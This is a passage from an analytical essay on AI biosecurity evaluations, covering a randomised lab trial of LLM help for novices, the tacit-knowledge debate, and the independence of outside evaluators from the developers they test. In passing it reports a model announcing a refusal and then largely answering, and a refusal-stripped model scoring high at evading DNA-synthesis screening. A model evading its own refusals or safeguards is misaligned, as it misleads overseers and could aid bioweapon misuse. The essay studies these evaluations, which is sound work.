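Two years of progress in AI probably explain part of the contrast with RAND's exercise. But RAND asked for a complete attack plan and left the safeguards on, while the later researchers asked for answers or protocols with clear marking criteria. Nobody has published a repeat of RAND's exercise with newer models that would separate these causes.

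### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the Active Site trial, which ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying biological subjects. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet with models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The filters that developers use to block dangerous biology conversations were off.

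Participants first had four hours of general training in using language models. They then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five harmless tasks that together stand in for the work of producing a virus. The only laboratory instruction they received was safety training. They had to find their own methods and choose the right supplies from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

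The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference was not significant (P = 0.759).

So few people finished that the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the lower actual rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It would have missed even a tripling of the odds about a quarter of the time.

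Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that a novice was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind with AI help, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the chance of any improvement at about 85%. They chose this analysis after the trial was over, which gives more room for choices that happen to favour one answer. The estimate also applies to single tasks, so it does not mean that a novice with AI is 1.4 times as likely to complete the whole sequence.

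Other results suggest a modest benefit. On one core task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider, 79.7% against 62.5%, and statistically significant. The group with models also finished the task about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps within the later tasks, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Active Site's own summary counted 16 of 17 steps, apparently because it divided the work differently.

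Records of how people used the models help explain why the benefit was small. On one task that few people completed, the models often gave wrong information. Participants with models ordered supplies sooner than the others, but were no more likely to order the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". On that task, models that beat specialists on question tests did not answer well, so the argument from score to danger failed at its first claim.

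Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while participants without models came to think they would have helped more. Both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource. Four in ten participants with models never uploaded a picture, although the models could interpret images.

AISI has described laboratory studies of its own that sound more alarming. It says that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a language model, and that those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. AISI has published no figures, and it does not say in its statement how novices without a model did. In the Active Site trial, more than half of the novices without a model completed one of the core tasks. Heavier use of the models in that trial did not clearly predict success on the task the researchers examined, although the estimate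 was too uncertain to rule out a fairly strong link. Even a clear link would not prove much, because people who ask more questions may be more determined.

### What the trial changes about the earlier findings

The trial weakens the inference from a better-than-specialist test score to a large benefit for beginners. It does not contradict the outside findings of 2024 and 2025. SecureBio and AISI reported that models answered troubleshooting questions better than specialists, and the trial did not repeat those tests. Hong and colleagues picked the models partly for their high scores on the virology test, so the scores and the laboratory results come from the same generation of models. The April 2025 result did not show that novices could do a virologist's bench work.

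The trial did not report separate results for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had designated, or o3, which OpenAI had left below High, because participants could switch between models. Its upper estimate of 2.62 times is just under the 2.8 times that Anthropic had treated as acceptable in its planning trial, so the effect would count as tolerable if the same level applied to laboratory tasks. But Anthropic set that level for written plans and has not said what it would accept in a laboratory.

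Evidence published in February 2026 does not make a precautionary designation from May or July 2025 a mistake. Nobody had run a trial of this size when Anthropic and OpenAI made their decisions. A trial could have shown their concern was unwarranted only if they had first said how large an effect worried them.

Ho and Berg had warned in 2025 that a laboratory trial could err in either direction, and Active Site's trial had features that could cause either error. Participants had a laboratory and materials from the first day, which spared them problems that a real attacker would face. But they had only eight weeks, could not study the tasks outside their sessions, and had no stronger motive than pay and curiosity. An attacker might spend a year, as Anthropic assumes in its threshold.

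The result also becomes outdated quickly. Participants had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks of the trial and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last five days. Torres told Hindustan Times in May 2026 that newer models seemed less likely to make the plausible errors that had held participants back. His group had scheduled a follow-up trial for later in the year. If wrong answers were the main problem, better models could change the outcome even with similar participants.

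The trial also did not test people with more training. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, said in the same article that those with advanced biology degrees might gain more. Anthropic later found that people with doctorates wrote better virology protocols, and wrote them much faster, with its models' help than colleagues did with only the internet. All of those protocols still contained an error that would have made the experiment fail.

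### Whether know-how can be put into words

The outside findings are weaker evidence of danger if laboratory work depends on skills that nobody can write down. *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) disputed that assumption in June 2025, three weeks after Anthropic's designation, and criticized the tests that developers relied on. RAND published the final version in December.

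*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, explains that Brent and McKelvey's argument depends on the idea that know-how stops being tacit once somebody has put it into words. They divide the know-how into separate abilities, such as choosing between methods or finding out why something failed, and argue that a model could give spoken or written guidance on each. If it can, tacit knowledge is a smaller barrier than the developers had assumed.

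Brent and McKelvey's main example is a Norwegian extremist with no scientific training who taught himself from the internet to build a bomb. They consider his work at least as complicated as the relevant laboratory work in biology. The case shows that a motivated person can learn difficult practical work without a teacher. But he did it without AI, so it is also evidence that the internet was already enough for some people, which would make the uplift from a model smaller. A single success also doesn't show how many others tried and failed.

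Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor at George Mason University who interviewed people from Cold War weapons programmes, makes the sceptics' argument in Hindustan Times that a person who needs a model's help will not know when its advice is bad. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, adds that the work takes more than carrying out one step and hoping the rest will follow.

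The study by SecureBio and Scale AI has some evidence on Ouagrham-Gormley's point. When novices with models said they were completely certain of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for novices without models. The models therefore made novices' certainty slightly more reliable, but more than half of the answers they felt sure of were still wrong.

The laboratory trial partly supports both sides. The researchers had expected one core task to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor, yet 55.3% of the novices completed it with only the internet. This supports Brent and McKelvey's view that apprenticeship is a weaker barrier than many people supposed, and it fits with Anthropic's 2024 pilot, in which everyone did better than the company expected. But the participants preferred YouTube, and they seem to have learned the skill largely by watching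 other people do it, which is different from having a chatbot describe it.

The trial also suggests that the sceptics may have been right about the outcome for partly the wrong reason. Novices with models did poorly on one task at least partly because the models got facts wrong, and facts can be written down. Better models would be of little help if poor manual skill were the only problem, but factual errors are the kind developers are best at removing.

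### Obstacles outside the laboratory

Most of the evaluations test biology but not the operational side of weapons development, which Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, told Transformer is less well understood. RAND's exercise is an exception, because its judges scored whether plans were workable as operations as well as biologically sound. The models did not significantly improve the combined scores.

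These obstacles, or a lack of people who want to overcome them, seem to have kept biological terrorism very rare. RAND found that only 36 of the 209,706 terrorist attacks recorded over 50 years used a biological weapon, or about one in 5,800. At least half of those 36 killed nobody. We can't tell from this record whether such attacks are rare because few people have the skill or because few want to carry them out.

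No published experiment has shown whether AI can help someone make a real pathogen, which may behave differently from the harmless substitute in the Active Site trial. Such a direct test may never be possible. According to Hindustan Times, making the components of a weapon to measure uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention.

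## How independent the outside evaluators were

Nobody can safely test the whole path from a chatbot's answer to a biological attack, so the public has to rely on evaluators who test parts of it. How much to trust them depends on how free they were to find and report something a developer would not like. To judge that freedom, outsiders can check who pays for a test, who chooses the questions, who grants access to the model and for how long, whether the evaluator gets a version that does not refuse requests, who may publish, and whether the developer has to respond.

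The table rates the main cases from 2024 and 2025. "High" means that, on that point, the evaluator was well placed to reach and report an unwelcome result.

| | UK AISI, May 2024 | Joint tests, late 2024 | Virology test, April 2025 | SecureBio's work for 2025 system cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | High: government | High: both governments | Medium: charities, but developers also pay SecureBio | Medium: developers sometimes cover the costs |
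| Who chooses the questions | High: the institute | High: the institutes | High: the test's makers | Medium: SecureBio writes them, but developers decide which to run themselves |
| Who grants access | High: nobody, as the models were public | Low: the developer, for a limited period | High: nobody, as the models were public | Low: the developer |
| Version without refusals | Medium: the institute got round refusals itself | Unclear | Low: public versions, as far as is known | High for ChatGPT agent |
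| Who may publish | High: the institute | Medium: the institutes, after release and without UK biology results | High: the test's makers | Low: findings appeared in the developer's document |
| Must the developer respond? | Low: no | Low: no | Low: no | Low: no |

UK AISI's May 2024 evaluation was the most independent because it tested publicly available models with public money. SecureBio's work for system cards examined models in the most depth, but developers controlled most of the conditions. No developer's published policy required it to respond to any of these findings. Anthropic's came closest, stating that the company's assessments should take outside evaluations into account.

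### Who pays

Running a difficult test costs roughly $1,000 to $10,000 per model, and building one costs far more, according to *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up* (Pillay, 2024). Developers sometimes cover the running costs, which leaves charities and governments to pay for the rest. Marius Hobbhahn, who directs Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception and similar dangers, told Pillay that he did not want a world "where the philanthropists effectively subsidize billion dollar companies". He thought developers should eventually pay for everything, because they create the risk. As the head of an evaluator, he would benefit from that, but he also pointed out that developers are better off when tests find fewer problems.

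SecureBio says in its published principles for assessing models that it asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no payment from others. It also says it never accepts funding that depends on the results, gives developers no control over its research, and promises to disclose in every public report whether it was paid. OpenAI covered SecureBio's costs for the GPT-5.5 assessment in April 2026.

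These rules address the blatant case of a developer buying a good result, but they do less about repeat business. SecureBio licenses its tests to several developers, and an evaluator that hopes to renew a contract has a reason to be lenient even if nobody asks it to be. SecureBio has also supplied data that developers used to build safeguards into their models. Financial auditors call this kind of problem self-review, because the auditor is judging something it helped make.

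SecureBio's funding arrangements have changed. In undated notes for question writers on one of its projects, SecureBio said that it did not intend to make money from the results and that donations paid for the work. Charities still pay for much of it. Good Ventures' *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a $37,000 grant in March 2025 to measure how a group of experts working together would do on the virology test, a comparison the published baseline lacked. Open Philanthropy, which recommended the grant, recommended another $18,550 for an online dashboard of models' biology scores. Under its new name, Coefficient Giving, it gave SecureBio's AI team a multi-year grant, according to Mueller and Donoughe.

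Open Philanthropy, which funded SecureBio, also employed Righetti when he criticised OpenAI's biology tests in a personal capacity. His argument depends on OpenAI's published numbers, which anyone can check, but the shared funder is relevant to whether he and SecureBio count as two separate outside voices.

Charitable money can also push evaluators the other way, toward finding danger. Funders who worry about engineered pandemics are more likely to support a group that keeps finding cause for concern than one that reports year after year that models are harmless. The Center for AI Safety campaigns on the dangers as well as building tests. In September 2026 its policy lead, Jason Hausenloy, said he anticipated a serious AI incident within a year, possibly involving a biological weapon, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*. None of this makes the virology scores wrong, since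 the developers got similar results when they ran the questions themselves. It matters more for how the Center's staff interpret the scores.

The Center also has industry ties. It built Humanity's Last Exam with Scale AI, a company that sells data and tests to developers including OpenAI and Anthropic. When xAI launched in 2023, it listed Hendrycks, the Center's director, as an adviser. His role there may explain xAI's early use of the virology test just as well as the scores do.

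SecureBio's income from governments has grown. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that it had joined a consortium, led by FAR.AI, that will develop biological tests for the European Commission over three years. The virology test will be part of the Commission's assessments. The contract was SecureBio's second large one with a government, after one with CAISI, the renamed American institute. Public contracts make SecureBio less dependent on developers, but a few organisations now supply tests to both governments and developers. FAR.AI, for example, had attacked ChatGPT agent's safeguards before OpenAI released it. If CAISI, the Commission and a developer report the same result in future, they may all have used SecureBio's questions.

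Apollo Research has a stricter rule than SecureBio on funding from the developers it evaluates. It says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* that it charges the market price for its work and takes no grants or investments from organisations whose models it expects to test. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI and has almost the same board, gave SecureBio $17.2 million for outbreak detection. The money went to a separate division with its own leadership and budget, and the Foundation gained no formal control over what SecureBio says about models. Apollo's rule would still seem to forbid such a grant if the Foundation and OpenAI count as one organisation.

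There is some evidence that the grant did not soften SecureBio's work. Its AI team published a critical assessment of GPT-5.5 while the Foundation was still deciding. But one report cannot rule out that evaluators become slightly more generous each year without noticing. Readers could detect that only by comparing SecureBio's findings with those of an evaluator that takes no money from developers, such as a government institute using its own questions.

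### Who chooses the questions

Evaluators had the most freedom in choosing or designing their tests. UK AISI wrote its own questions, and US AISI picked a public benchmark. As far as the record shows, the virology test's makers chose their topics and experts without needing a developer's approval.

Developers can still train on a test, on purpose or by accident, and raise a model's score without raising its ability. SecureBio keeps some questions private and regularly checks whether models do worse on these than on the questions it has shared. It does not give developers the answers to its private tests, and it reports only overall scores so that nobody can work on individual questions. Its contracts forbid training on any of the questions.

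The same precautions matter for a developer that wants a low score. A developer that runs an outsider's test itself, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with SecureBio's virology questions, chooses the model version, the number of attempts and the tools, so the score depends on the developer's choices even if the questions are independent.

### Early access and freedom to publish

An evaluator who tests a model before its release can find a danger while the developer still has time to act, but the developer sets the dates and conditions and may want a say in what the evaluator publishes. An evaluator who waits for the release needs nobody's permission, but by then anyone can use the model. The virology paper tested models after release, so it could compare several companies' models freely and by name, but those models had already been public for anything from a week to more than a year.

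Pre-release access in 2024 was voluntary and short. Pillay noted that no developer had a binding obligation to let third parties test its leading models, although the main American companies had promised the Biden administration in 2023 that they would allow some external probing. The British institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The people at that meeting needed one another's goodwill, and an institute without legal powers has to consider whether it will lose access to the next model if it publishes a hostile report.

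Before the joint tests, UK AISI ran its first known test of this kind for Anthropic, examining a nearly final version of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. It shared the results with US AISI. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum commentary from the time, inferred that UK AISI had received only shallow access, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything more. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside groups turn its safety filters down or off. The inference about Anthropic is only a guess based on what the company left out, but if it is right, UK AISI could have missed abilities that users with more time would find.

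UK AISI dates the first model to beat its experts at troubleshooting to mid-2024 but does not name it. The original Claude 3.5 Sonnet is one candidate, because it dates from those months and scored above the virologists' average on SecureBio's test, but so are others from the same period, such as GPT-4o. If it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, UK AISI's most important early result may have come from access that Anthropic had granted, and the terms of that access could have affected publication. If the institute got the result by testing a public model, it would not have needed a developer's permission to publish.

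SecureBio's two assessments for OpenAI in 2026 show how much the test conditions matter. For GPT-5.5, three SecureBio scientists spent about 22 hours questioning the model by hand during their week of access in April. The separate content filter was off, but the model had still been trained to refuse some requests. In one test, on designing proteins with specialist software, it refused so often on most of the tasks that SecureBio could conclude little about its ability.

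Two months later, OpenAI also provided a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with the trained refusals removed. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives this version the highest score SecureBio had recorded on a test of getting past the safety screening that DNA suppliers use, though the method it found would have been inconvenient in practice. The version meant for release refused the task. With only that version, SecureBio would have learned nothing about an ability that an attacker might reach by defeating the safeguards.

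OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full ability, and SecureBio kept control of its methods. Such suggestions can help because the developer knows its model best, and under-testing was one of the main complaints against companies in 2025. They become a problem only if the evaluator relies on them alone.

SecureBio now tries to combine early access with the freedom to publish. Developers can see a report in advance and mark confidential business information for removal, but they cannot remove results because they are unfavourable. SecureBio publishes its own report alongside the company's, so that readers do not have to rely on the company's summary. In July 2025, by contrast, the public learned what SecureBio's staff thought of ChatGPT agent from OpenAI's system card.

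SecureBio has published results that a company would have little reason to highlight. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, after its limited release, refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. It also found that GPT-5.5 sometimes announced a refusal and then gave much of the answer anyway, presented as a safer alternative.

Under these terms, if SecureBio publishes alongside the developer, the developer's launch date determines when the public learns the results. A result from March on a model released in September could stay private for six months, and a result on a model that is never released might never appear. SecureBio could publish earlier only if the developer agreed or if it was willing to risk not being invited to test the next model.

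### Withholding results for security

Security is the strongest reason for an evaluator, even one with no ties to a developer, to withhold its findings. A detailed biology report could show an attacker which model to use, which questions it answers well and which of its refusals are easy to avoid. A government body such as UK AISI has to consider this risk more than most evaluators do.

An evaluator can publish a summary without the questions, as UK AISI did in May 2024. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 gave more detail but still withheld the dangerous parts. To explain how the model's refusals failed, it quoted one of them and replaced the dangerous goal and the names of the relevant tools with bracketed descriptions, so readers could understand the failure without learning how to exploit it on that subject.

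SecureBio also limits when it can use security as an excuse to withhold material. It does so if the material is on a list of topics it thinks models should refuse, or if academics, civil society groups and governments advise against publication. When it leaves something out, it says whether the omission affects its conclusions. UK AISI could have followed this last rule in 2024 at almost no risk. A sentence on whether its unpublished biology results agreed with the American ones would have been very informative.

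Outsiders cannot check a summary. A reader who sees only "expert level" cannot tell whether the questions were hard, the marking was lenient or the experts made an effort. Someone outside the evaluator, such as a cleared official, another institute or a trusted non-profit, has to see the full material, even if the public does not. Anthropic tried a version of this in 2026.

### The arrangements of 2026

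In February 2026, Anthropic published the first of the risk reports it promises every three to six months under its new safety policy. The reports cover chemical and biological weapons among other dangers. Anthropic also pledged to "work towards a practice of" seeking public external review of them, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. That wording commits the company to very little, and a bad review does not by itself block a release. But Anthropic did let two outside groups read parts of the first report and the private evidence behind them.

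SecureBio reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section, and Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* listed the result with SecureBio's description of it as "the first of its kind". The reviewers could see the non-public evidence behind Anthropic's conclusion and ask follow-up questions. Unlike testing a model, this kind of review assesses whether the company's evidence supports its claim. Outsiders who judged the companies' biology claims in 2024 and 2025 usually had only the published documents, so Ho and Berg had to take Anthropic's planning trial largely on trust.

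METR reviewed the section on AI systems that automate research, not biology, and wrote in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR (2026) published this original review on 8 May together with an updated one that accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make, and an appendix set out the differences. Readers can therefore follow the outside criticism and the company's response, which was almost impossible for the biology findings of 2024. Anthropic was under no obligation to change anything.

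Outside review is most useful where a company would otherwise be checking itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that Anthropic disclosed in 2026. Anthropic had one of its own models search the conversations for signs that anyone had exploited the lapse. The model flagged 1,197 as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and 30 more and found no clearly concerning misuse. That conclusion may well be right, but an Anthropic model chose which conversations people would read.

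External review would have done little to make the 2024 findings public sooner. A review covers what the developer knows, so it could not have released UK AISI's results. It could have covered Anthropic's finding that its October 2024 model outscored virologists, but a report every three to six months would have come out between January and April 2025, and Anthropic disclosed that result in February anyway. External review has also not become routine for biology. When Anthropic later assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 for the danger of new biological weapons, it disclosed no outside check of its judgement, although outsiders had examined the model for other risks.

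SecureBio's terms for testing models before release would have made more difference. Had UK AISI followed them in 2024, it would have published a summary of its biology results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 that November and December, about a year before its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. If its troubleshooting result came from a pre-release test in June 2024, a summary could have appeared that month, 18 months sooner than it did and 11 months before Anthropic's designation. This assumes that the developers' terms, rather than a decision by the institute or the government, prevented earlier publication.

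Embedded evaluators would go further, because they could see test results when the company does, months before a launch. They could also record when a developer first ran a test, when it learned the human score and what it decided next, all of which is missing from the history of 2024. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Sam Altman had pledged that OpenAI would match this.

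OpenAI published its models' virology scores in December 2024 but did not disclose until twelve weeks later that the models had beaten the average human. An embedded evaluator who knew the human average in December and was free to publish could have disclosed this at the time. The pledges would therefore have made the 2024 findings public sooner only if they gave evaluators a right to report, including when the company disagreed about the timing.

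The British government has also created an AI Biosecurity Lab to work on detecting outbreaks early and developing vaccines and treatments faster. The St Kitts Nevis Observer reports that the government is providing £100 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic have together committed up to £200 million in computing power, credits for using their models, access to restricted models and technical support. Testing AI models for danger is not among the lab's stated tasks, so it would not have produced any of the 2024 findings.

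Company support for the lab could still affect the independence of UK AISI's evaluators. The lab is a separate non-profit with no authority over UK AISI, but both are part of the same government's work on AI. Up to two thirds of the lab's announced resources come from companies whose models UK AISI evaluates, and much of that is access the companies could later reduce. A minister deciding whether to publish a damaging biology result about one of those companies would have more to lose than in 2024.

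Governments could remove some of this dependence by making access and disclosure compulsory. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of the British institute, told The Star that she worries most about how fast the technology moves compared with the institutions that have to respond. Governments have mostly not set up a review system for AI like the one for new medicines. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that they require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, engage external evaluators and disclose the results. Such a law would have ensured that somebody published an account of the biology tests in 2024, but an unwelcome result would come out only if the evaluator, not the developer, wrote the account.
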